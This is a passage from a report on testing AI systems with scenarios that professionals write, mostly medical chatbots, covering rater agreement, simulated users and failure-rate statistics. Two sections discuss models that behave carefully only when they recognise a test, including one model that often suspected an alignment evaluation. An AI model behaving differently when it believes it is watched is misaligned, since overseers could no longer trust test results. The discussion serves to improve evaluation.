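The workshop provides only weak evidence about risk. Participants had no live system to test, and an hour's discussion of an imaginary tool cannot show that a real one would be useless to an attacker. No comparison group discussed benefits, misuse and solutions separately, so only the organisers' impressions support the value of discussing them in sequence. The format would still be easy to reuse. Nurses could write stories about the discharge tool, security specialists could look for ways to abuse it, and both groups could then meet the hospital's managers to decide what to change.

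### Misuse and concealment

The discharge coordinator's story about Mrs Okafor involves no malicious use, and the members of the public who guessed at a chatbot's failures rarely mentioned it either. If a facilitator raises the subject, a nurse might suggest that somebody could tamper with a patient's record to distort the tool's output, but a security specialist would be needed to find out whether that would work.

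Concealed behaviour is even harder to find with scenarios. Suppose an AI coding tool works carefully when its input looks like a test and takes shortcuts otherwise. Programmers writing scenarios about it can describe only what they have noticed or can imagine, and the code it writes may look fine to them. Running the tool during the workshop may not help, because its input there could also look like a test.

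Specialists have better ways to investigate whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They can give it the same task many times, with and without signs of a test, and compare the results. If the developer gives them enough access, they can also study the model's written reasoning or internal activity. These methods may still fail, because the model might recognise the test anyway. Professionals could make that less likely by supplying realistic material. A patient record full of a ward's own abbreviations and half-finished notes is harder to tell from real work than a specialist's tidy test case.

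### What a direct comparison would need

Chang and colleagues come closest to comparing the two kinds of tester. They remark that, at the Stanford workshop, participants with medical backgrounds contributed realistic and ethically difficult cases, while the more technical participants suggested ways of wording prompts that tested the model's limits. This fits the contrast between the methods, but it is an impression of mixed groups, not a count of what each kind of participant found.

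A proper comparison would have to separate the effect of who takes part from the effect of what they are asked to do. A hospital could set up four kinds of group: nurses who write scenarios, nurses who probe the tool, security specialists who write scenarios and security specialists who probe the tool. It would need several groups of each kind, all with the same information and the same number of hours. Assessors who didn't know which group had produced which list would then compare the listed faults with the problems that came up during a year's trial on the wards. If nurses who probed the tool reported as few workload problems as the specialists did, the probing task would be the reason those problems were missed, and adding nurses to red teams would not reveal them.

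## Can participants' scenarios be turned into measurements?

Participants' scenarios can be turned into measurements, but part of the story is lost. To learn how often a failure happens, testers need a version of the scenario that they can run many times and score the same way each time. The result shows how the system behaves on those test items, and it may behave quite differently with real users.

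Turning a participant's scenario into a measurement takes five steps. Testers fix the facts of the case so every run starts from the same situation. They change one feature at a time so they know what caused any difference. They run the system repeatedly, because a chatbot can answer a message well once and badly the next time. They score each result against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Finally, they report how often the system failed, with a range that allows for chance.

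### SAFE-Teen: from 106 stories to 32,555 conversations

In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) fixed the facts, varied one feature at a time and scored the results against a rubric, on a large scale. They published many of the counts needed to work out a range, but did not repeat the tests. Twelve American clinicians with experience of adolescent mental health wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers who turn to a chatbot, and recorded whether each was real or invented. They described the teenager's circumstances, wrote an opening message, listed facts that might come out later and said what a safe reply should include. A second clinician then checked that the age, wording and level of risk sounded realistic.

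The clinicians also chose to vary how openly the teenager answers a question, whether they accept an offer of help, and how they react when the chatbot refuses a request. For example, if the chatbot declined to say whether a teenager had a particular disorder, the researchers copied the conversation at that point and continued each copy with a different reply. The teenager accepts the refusal in one copy, rephrases the request in another, and applies emotional pressure in a third. The copies are identical up to that point, so any later difference comes from the teenager's reply or from chance. This branching turned the 106 scenarios into 983 versions.

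An AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the teenager. It followed the clinician's outline but adapted its wording to the chatbot's replies, for up to 20 exchanges. The researchers tested 18 chatbot set-ups with and without an added instruction, which gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and told the chatbot to put safety first. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored the conversations as pass, partial or fail against 22 criteria. On each set-up, the researchers ran each version at most once with the instruction and once without it. Chance could therefore explain any single difference between branches, but it is less likely to explain a large average difference across many scenarios.

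| | Failure rate without the instruction | Failure rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The instruction explicitly warned against emotional dependence, so the large improvement on that criterion is unsurprising. The improvement is also smaller than it looks, because many failures became only partial passes, and full passes rose only from about 4% to 18%. Chatbots have to recognise signs of suicide risk for themselves, and they missed these signs no less often than before.

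Without the added instruction, failures rose by 11.8 percentage points for mental-health diagnosis and 9.7 points for advice on medication when the teenager pushed back against a refusal. With the instruction, they still rose by 9.9 and 7.7 points. Declining outside help raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 points without the instruction, but by only 1.6 points with it.

These comparisons are the best evidence in the study. The clinicians knew that teenagers argue, and branching the conversations measured how arguing affects a chatbot's responses. The difference between two copies of a conversation also depends less on the clinicians' choice of scenarios than an overall failure rate does.

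The researchers also examined the reasoning that nine of the chatbots recorded before replying. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning didn't identify a risk, 58% when it identified the risk but didn't plan everything the rubric required, and 14% when it planned every required step. Risks may have been easier to identify in the easier cases, but the results are some evidence that developers should work on what a chatbot does after it identifies a risk.

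### What the 43.3% counts

Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of that scenario's branches, so the 43.3% figure is not the chance that a conversation goes wrong. More branches give the chatbot more chances to fail. If a chatbot failed a random 6% of conversations, the chance of at least one failure in nine would be 1 − 0.94^9, or 43%.

SAFE-Teen's chatbots did worse than that in single conversations. In the branches where the teenager accepted help, the failure rate across all criteria was 19.9% without the instruction. The 43.3% figure is a reasonable measure of whether a chatbot is reliable however a teenager responds, but it greatly overstates the failure rate in any one conversation.

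The failure rates for individual chatbots are also uncertain. With the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 2 of 85 checks (2.4%) on the criteria about relationships with the user, and GPT-6.1 Sol failed 3 of 67 (4.5%). If the checks were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.3% to 8% and about 1% to 13%, so there is no good reason to prefer either model based on these figures.

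### Interviewing a simulated psychiatric patient

SAFE-Teen had no human comparison, so it can't show how often a clinician would have failed the same criteria. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI interviewer with six clinicians by having them question the same simulated patients. Intake is the first structured conversation between a psychiatric patient and a clinician.

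Behavioural-health professionals and trainees on the team wrote each patient as a vignette, a short fixed description of a case. Each vignette had ten yes-or-no facts to discover, such as whether the patient drank alcohol or had children, and a safety concern such as a risk of self-harm. An early version of the simulated patient made up medical history, so the researchers gave each patient about 200 written memories. The software retrieved the five most relevant to each question.

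Even then, one patient described past psychotherapy in one session and denied it in two others, because the vignette didn't mention therapy. The researchers concluded that a vignette "should specify its negatives as deliberately as its positives".

The AI interviewer was GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that the hospital had approved for handling patient information. The researchers ran it ten times.

| | Clinicians | GPT-4o |
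|---|---|---|
| Facts present in the vignette that the interviewer found | 7 of 18 (39%) | 22 of 25 (88%) |
| Answers inferred on topics that never came up | 5 of 18 (28%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Sessions that identified the safety concern | 3 of 6 | 9 of 10 |
| Of those, sessions that established relevant details | 2 of 3 | 3 of 9 |

GPT-4o would have clearly won on a single score for facts found, but in six of its ten runs it changed the subject without acknowledging something worrying the patient had disclosed. When a patient gave a clinician a similarly evasive answer, the clinician pursued it for six turns. This took time that could have gone to the ten facts, so an interviewer can score lower on the first row of the table by doing the more important job well.

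The pilot had too few sessions to show whether clinicians or GPT-4o handled risk better. Shi and colleagues emphasise that clinicians established details in two-thirds of the cases they identified, and GPT-4o in only one-third of those it identified. But as a share of all sessions, the results are almost the same, at 2 of 6 for clinicians and 3 of 10 for GPT-4o. The clinicians also had 20 minutes for a task that routinely takes them over an hour. The pilot is more useful for deciding what a hospital should measure than for comparing clinicians with AI.

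### What a test item leaves out

With a vignette, the system skips some of the hardest work, because the writer has already decided which facts matter and put them in order. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap" and cites an older study in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. Getting a clear account is therefore a large part of making a diagnosis, and a tidy vignette doesn't test it.

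The form of the answer can matter as much as the facts. In a widely reported study of ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Their test required a letter from A to D and ruled out clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the original vignettes to six other models in several formats. On the four vignettes behind the 51.6%, the models failed as follows:

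| Format | Responses that were not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer in free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer as a letter | 21% |

Every free-text answer counted as a failure included advice to see someone the same day. The graders had to place that advice on a four-point scale, and they scored it as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Many answers also included advice to check for certain signs and go to hospital if they appeared, which is sensible in a conversation but hard to score as a single reply.

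Free text can also make a model look better. In an earlier experiment by the same team, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts at an asthma case, but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. Both Claude models were right every time in both formats. Testers should try more than one format before they report a failure rate.

Test items also tend to leave out the workplace. A hospital that turned the discharge-summary story into several hundred test records could measure how often the draft was wrong, but not how often a nurse noticed the error and had no way to stop it.

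### Models that do well alone may help people much less

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), provides the clearest evidence of how much the user matters. It tested 1,298 people in the UK on medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

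Participants imagined they were the patient. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a comparison group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
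| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16, the person's first message left out important information. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but people often didn't include it in their final answer. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

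The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, and collected the data that autumn. Current models are far more capable and may be better at asking for missing information, so these percentages shouldn't be taken to describe today's chatbots. The participants were also calm, healthy people imagining an illness. The study still shows that a model's score on a complete scenario can't replace a test with users.

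Newer experiments have tested doctors, with better results. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomised study in which a GPT-5.4 assistant produced modest gains, but doctors using it still did worse than leading models working alone. The assistant often made good recommendations that the doctors left out of their answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

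### One scenario, three kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to measure such gaps in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme by testing applications in several ways on shared scenarios. The pilot, ARIA 0.1, had three scenarios: discussing television programmes without giving away the plot, planning meals for people with different needs, and giving travel advice.

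Each scenario went through three kinds of test. Model testing checked what an application could do in response to set prompts. Red-teamers tried to make it break its rules, and field testers used it much as ordinary people would. Reviewers then labelled the conversations, and the testers answered questions about their experience. NIST combined these results into a measure it calls the Contextual Robustness Index.

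The television task was a harmless stand-in for keeping restricted information private. Suppose an application reveals no endings in response to the set prompts, but reveals one to a field tester chatting about a favourite character. Because both tests use the same rule, the difference in results shows what the set prompts missed. If the application reveals endings only to red-teamers, its developers have a different problem to fix.

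The pilot tested the method on low-stakes tasks, so it provides little evidence of how dangerous any application would be in a hospital. NIST also chose the tasks itself. A hospital could use the same design with scenarios its own staff had written and with some of those staff as field testers.

### Can a simulated user replace a real one?

Field testing is slow, and nobody should test an unproven chatbot on suicidal teenagers. Simulated users are an alternative, but they can be misleading.

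Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with an AI model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than people had. They also varied too little, choosing the right course of action either every time or never for 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot. How well they named conditions in a scenario did not predict how well people did in it.

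Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in customer service in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 airline and shopping tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at once and seldom complained when the AI agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models didn't reliably simulate customers more realistically. The people in the study were also following instructions, so real customers might differ even more from the simulated ones.

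SAFE-Teen's most interesting results depend on pushback. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined pushback in real chatbot conversations. Real users pushed back in 20.5% of cases after the chatbot challenged something they had said, and in 8.2% after it agreed with them. A simulated user based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back in 27.1% of cases whether the chatbot had challenged it or agreed. It reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right, and sometimes corrected claims its own character had made. Other simulators responded to disagreement more like people do, though several pushed back far too often. An AI model labelled all the replies, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

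SAFE-Teen avoids part of this problem because the researchers decided when the teenager would push back. Its results still don't show how often real teenagers would push back, or whether their words would have the same effect.

The clinicians who compared two candidate simulators rated GPT-5.6 Terra "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. But no teenagers checked its messages, and clinicians may misjudge how realistic they are. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes another mental-health test, points out that clinicians know how people talk in therapy, while people tend to be much more direct with a chatbot.

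Real conversations can improve a simulation. *SIM-UT* (2026) based its simulated users on conversations with medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, and local teams checked the simulated users. The paper still recommends monitoring the chatbots after launch, because real conversations are longer and more varied than simulated ones.

### What can testers conclude if nothing goes wrong?

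Even if a system passes every test, its true failure rate may not be zero, and a simple calculation gives a plausible upper limit.

If the system fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so:

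p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above the bound, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20.

| Independent trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Forty scenarios are a lot for a workshop to produce, but even if a system passes all forty, testers can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 15. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 3,000 would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 0.16%.

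Running each of 40 scenarios 75 times gives 3,000 trials and a precise failure rate for those 40 scenarios, but the runs are not independent evidence about the next scenario. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ (rho) measures how alike those runs are. ρ is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if a scenario always gives the same result.

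| ρ | What 3,000 runs of 40 scenarios are worth | Upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 independent trials | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 357 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 79 | 4% |
| 1 | 40 | 7% |

High values are plausible, since most of Oxford's simulated patients either always or never chose correctly in a given scenario. The 51.6% for ChatGPT Health has the same weakness, because it represents 33 failures in 64 responses to versions of only four vignettes.

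Some researchers partly allow for this. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, scored 2,100 chatbot replies but treated each ten-reply conversation as one observation, which left 210. Those conversations covered only 14 scenarios, each run five times on three models.

### Seven per cent of what?

The rule of three also assumes that testers drew their scenarios at random from the situations in which people will use the system. Workshop participants instead choose stories because they seem important, worrying or easy to remember.

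This can make the system look either less safe or safer than it is. If nurses write only about their most dangerous cases, the system may fail much less often on an ordinary day than in their scenarios. If the supplier has already fixed the faults that most people think of, the remaining failures may be in situations that nobody wrote about. Forty passes would still be encouraging for those forty situations, but the 7% bound would not clearly apply to the ward as a whole.

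The measured rate of harm can depend heavily on which scenarios are chosen. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested the companion chatbot Replika in 25 high-risk scenarios, using simulated users with conditions such as depression and eating disorders. They classed 15.2% of its replies as harmful overall, but 62.5% in scenarios where a user with an eating disorder tried to make up for having eaten. More scenarios of that kind would have raised the overall rate without any change in Replika.

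Usage records can help fix this. In an invented example, a company has a chatbot that tells people how urgently they need medical care. Of its recorded conversations, 90% are routine, 9% urgent and 1% emergencies. Testers draw 100 cases at random from each group and run each case once.

| Type of case | Share of real use | Failures in 100 tests | Expected failures in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
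| Routine | 90% | 1 | 900 |
| Urgent | 9% | 5 | 450 |
| Emergency | 1% | 20 | 200 |

The raw failure rate is 26 in 300, or 8.7%. The rate weighted by real use is (0.90 × 1%) + (0.09 × 5%) + (0.01 × 20%), or 1.55%. The weighted rate is the better estimate of how often the chatbot fails overall, but it makes a chatbot that mishandles one emergency in five look fairly safe. The company should therefore report the rate for emergencies separately.

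The 1.55% is still a rough estimate. One failure in 100 routine cases is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, and routine cases have most of the weight in the overall figure. To make that figure more precise, the company should test more routine cases, even though workshop participants would probably find them dull.

Some products have suitable records. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 completed sessions on a public symptom checker that sorted each one into one of five levels of urgency. A new product has no such records, and a hospital's patients may differ from a website's visitors. Weighting also can't add a type of case that testers left out, which is a good reason to keep collecting professionals' stories.

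### Models may recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way during a test as in real use. If a model is more careful when its inputs look like a test, it could pass 3,000 trials and still fail regularly afterwards.

Models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one alignment test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, and one alignment test may not be typical of tests based on medical or workplace scenarios. But it means testers can't assume that a capable model will believe a scenario is real.

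Some test items are easy to recognize as tests. A message that lists symptoms in perfect order, offers four lettered answers and forbids questions looks like an exam. Realistic material from professionals should make a test harder to recognize, although a simulated user may reveal it after a few replies.

Once a system is in use, a hospital can check the test results by having clinicians use the same rubric to score a random sample of real conversations, with patients' permission. If the system fails 1% of test cases but 4% of similar real ones, the test has understated the failure rate. The model may have detected that it was being tested, or the scenarios may have been too easy. Rerunning some of the real conversations as test cases, with the names changed, would help to show which.

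## How far can participants' judgements be trusted?

Participants' judgements are most trustworthy about how their own work is organised, and least trustworthy about how often something will go wrong or how much harm it will do. Professionals who rate the same AI answer often disagree, and separate teams examining the same process can produce very different lists of problems. Almost no studies have directly tested scenario assessments for such disagreement, so most of the evidence comes from similar methods, some of which long predate chatbots.

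### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate the same 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. After practising with the rubric together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists separately scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm.

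The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). This is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the replies:

ICC = variation between replies / (variation between replies + variation between raters + leftover variation)

Suppose two teachers mark the same three essays. One gives 5, 4 and 3, and the other gives 3, 2 and 1. They rank the essays in the same order, but the ICC is only 0.33, because two-thirds of the variation comes from one teacher marking more harshly. The ICC also falls when the essays are about equally good, because differences between the essays then account for less of the variation in marks.

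Agreement among the three psychiatrists, measured by ICC, ranged from 0.09 for whether the chatbot made its limits clear to 0.30 for how well it showed that it had listened. The researchers treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the psychiatrists' marks would raise reliability only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

Jafari and colleagues stress that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most. On a five-point scale, marks for replies that might encourage suicidal thoughts differed from the psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. But the psychiatrists disagreed just as much about replies that might reinforce hallucinations. Disagreement was greater on some of the most dangerous subjects, but only by about 0.14 points.

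### A test on which clinicians agreed

Clinicians agreed much better in a study of VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, report agreement of 0.77. Their figure is not an ICC but a different statistic, Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

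Like Cohen's kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The psychiatrists' overall alpha was 0.15, so the gap between the studies is wider than the difference between 0.77 and the psychiatrists' ICC.

| | Psychiatrists' study | VERA-MH study |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 360 single replies | 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Raters | 3 psychiatrists, who each rated everything | 6 psychologists, counsellors and therapists, 3 per conversation |
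| Scale | 8 factors, marked 1 to 5 | 5 dimensions, each with 4 named categories |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training, then feedback after each batch of 30 conversations |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.15 | 0.77 |

The VERA-MH clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that built the test, so they may have shared habits and policies on risk. They also filled in a form with 30 specific items, which left less to their discretion.

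The content of the rubrics probably matters a good deal too. When the psychiatrists judged whether a chatbot set proper boundaries, Expert C gave high marks only if it reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Expert A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4. The VERA-MH rubric includes a rule on this, under which a chatbot that fails to remind the user that it is an AI can't get the top rating for boundaries.

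Clinicians who use that rubric can agree on a rating even if they disagree about whether such reminders matter. Their agreement shows that people can apply the rubric consistently, but is little evidence that the rubric is right. When Bentley and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the same conversations five times, its ratings agreed at 0.98, but any mistake in the rubric would have affected all five rounds.

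Even after this preparation, at least one of the three clinicians dissented on 25% of the ratings. The most common disagreement was between the best category and the worst, probably because changing one answer on the form can move a conversation from one to the other.

### Mistakes or different philosophies?

Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists' disagreement was mostly not error. In interviews, Expert A put avoiding harm first. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make someone close the chat and never try again. Expert C thought that a reply suited to one culture might be completely wrong for another. If these are different philosophies of care, more training would only pressure an expert to give up a defensible view. Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 would give a 3, which neither of them chose, and would hide their disagreement.

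Much of the disagreement may instead have come from vague descriptions, lapses of attention or one colleague's habit of marking harshly. The study can't fully separate these causes from differences in philosophy, because nobody rated any reply twice. The interviews also took place after the rating, so participants may have rationalised inconsistent marks.

The paper also contradicts itself about the harm scales. In the methods section, 5 is the best mark on every factor, but in the results section, a high mark means more harm. Expert C's average marks for harm were above 4.7, so C thought the replies were either very dangerous, as the researchers assume in their account of C's philosophy, or almost harmless but not very good.

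The dispute about boundaries looks like a difference of principle, because Expert C stated a clear rule and followed it. The evidence on the other factors is weaker. The researchers could have the psychiatrists rate some replies again a month later to show how consistent each of them is. They could also ask the psychiatrists which of two replies is better, which would remove the effect of harsh marking.

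Organisers of a scenario assessment can prevent some of this confusion by separating questions of fact from questions of value. Nearly everyone will agree on whether a chatbot said it was an AI, but they may disagree on whether it should have. A report can show how participants divided on the second question and give the reasons on each side. Jafari and colleagues similarly recommend that experts state their approach before they start rating, and that strong disagreement lead to more cautious behaviour by the AI or a review by a person.

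### Would a second team find the same problems?

Hospitals have used failure mode and effects analysis, a method closely related to scenario assessment, since the early 1990s. A group of staff maps the steps of a process and lists what could fail at each one. They usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its likelihood and how hard it would be to detect, then multiply the three scores to rank the failures.

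Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, examined two teams' analyses of how staff prescribed, gave and monitored the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams came from different hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, compares their results. Each team listed about 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams disagreed about which five failures were the worst, and their total risk scores were 1,165 and 4,518. One team made 26 recommendations and the other made 39, with only 9 in common.

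Seventeen shared failures out of 83 different ones is an overlap of 20%. This doesn't mean that either list was wrong. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation gives a rough idea of how many failures there were to find:

estimated total = (50 × 50) / 17 ≈ 147

On this estimate, the two teams together found 83 of 147 failures, or just over half. The calculation assumes that all failures are equally easy to think of and that everything listed could really happen. If some failures are much more obvious than others, both teams will list those, and the true total will be higher than 147.

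Shebl and colleagues also compared the lists with the trust's incident reports for the previous three years. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved missed doses, the problem staff had reported most often. These incidents had already happened, so the comparison tested whether the teams could identify known problems, which should be easier than predicting new ones.

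The teams also rated failures as more frequent and more severe than the incident reports suggested. Their frequency ratings may have been closer to the truth than the reports, because staff don't report every incident. The teams' descriptions of their own work were more reliable. A researcher who shadowed pharmacists for two weeks and watched nurses give the drugs found that both teams had mapped the main steps correctly.

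Teams with more in common can agree more closely. Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, divided 13 pharmacists at one Sri Lankan hospital into two teams. Both teams had the same facilitator and had attended the same safety workshop. The paper states that 69 of 90 failures were common to both teams, but its table lists 42 distinct failures, of which 24 (57%) were shared. The teams still disagreed about risk. One team's combined score for writing the wrong dose or frequency on a label was 36, and the other's was 6. People with the same job and training may also miss the same things, so a high overlap doesn't show that a list is complete.

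### The evaluator effect

Usability researchers have the same difficulty, which they call the evaluator effect. In *The evaluator effect* (2003), Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies in which several people assessed the same product with the same method. For each pair of evaluators, they divided the number of problems both found by the number either found. The average overlap ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies, and experience did not remove the effect.

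Evaluators find different problems partly because they often watch different users, but they also do so when they watch the same ones. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyse the same four recorded sessions. Of the 93 problems they found between them, 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% by only one.

Sauro collected 33 results in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* and found a median overlap of 27% between evaluators. He reports a median of 59% for studies in which all the evaluators had watched the same users, but the ten such results marked in his table have a median of about 50%.

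These percentages can't be applied directly to AI. Usability evaluators look at a product that exists, while people in a scenario assessment also invent the events, so two groups' findings would probably overlap less. An AI system may also give each group different answers to the same question. But two groups of nurses from the same ward know the same routines and may well think of the same obstacles.

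Any measure of overlap also depends on who decides whether two descriptions refer to the same problem. In the invented example of the discharge summaries, "only doctors can edit the summary" and "the nurse can't delay the discharge" could count as one problem or two. Only one of the studies in Sauro's review explained how these decisions were made.

Hertzum and Jacobsen blame the evaluator effect on vague goals, procedures and ideas of what counts as a problem. Scenario assessments have no standard protocol, so they can have all three faults.

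### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Participants may also misjudge how a system affects their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. In the trial, 16 programmers chose tasks from their own projects, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers thought that AI had saved them time. According to a later report by METR (2026), their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points on average.

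The 19% figure is out of date as a measure of AI. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools from August 2025. The ten programmers who returned took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. The true gain was probably larger, because many programmers declined to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI has also improved since then. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with a newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older one.

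Still, these programmers got the direction of the effect wrong even though they were experienced, were working on their own projects and had just done the tasks. The cancer-care professionals had much less to go on when they imagined how a framework would restore their skills.

Speed may be unusually hard to judge, though, because people have to compare the time they took with the time they would have taken otherwise. A nurse who says she can't edit a summary in the software doesn't have to estimate anything, so the trial is no reason to doubt her.

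Knowing about the error may make people more careful. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, their median estimates of how much AI had multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR thinks this is probably because its staff knew about the earlier findings and were closer to the truth, but admits that they may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

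### Invented cases and real decisions

People's answers to invented cases can match their behaviour quite well. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) studied referendums in which some Swiss towns had decided whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters had received a short description of each applicant. The researchers later showed people from the same population similar descriptions of invented applicants. Largely the same characteristics, such as country of origin, influenced the survey answers and the real votes. In the most accurate version of the survey, which showed two applicants side by side, the estimated effects of these characteristics were on average within about two percentage points of the real ones.

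That survey closely resembled the real decision, in which a voter read a description and then chose. Scenario assessments are seldom as close to real work. A nurse in a meeting room may sincerely say she would stop an unsafe discharge, then let it go ahead on a busy Friday with an ambulance crew waiting. The Swiss study tested whether the same details influenced people in both settings, so it better supports using stories to learn what affects a decision than to predict how often people will make it. Organisers can narrow the gap by giving participants the real screen, a realistic time limit and some interruptions.

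Imagining an event can also change how likely it seems. In an experiment by Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), students imagined catching a disease. Those given symptoms that were easy to picture then thought they were more likely to catch it, while those given vague symptoms thought they were less likely. A group that has just written a vivid story about a patient with failing kidneys may therefore overrate that risk and underrate a harm that is hard to picture, such as a gradual loss of privacy.

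People also tend to judge an event more likely when it is broken into parts. Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked students how likely it was that a person's death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. The higher figure was closer to the truth, because natural causes account for more than nine in ten deaths in the United States. Listing the ways a system could fail may likewise correct a group's underestimate of the risk or push its estimate too high, and the group can't tell which without data.

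Detailed stories have a further problem, because each added event makes a story more convincing but less probable. Suppose that the discharge tool wrongly lists a paused medicine in 2% of relevant cases. The doctor misses half of these errors, the nurse can't correct half of those that remain, and the family restarts the medicine in 80% of the cases that get that far. The chance of the whole sequence is:

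0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.004

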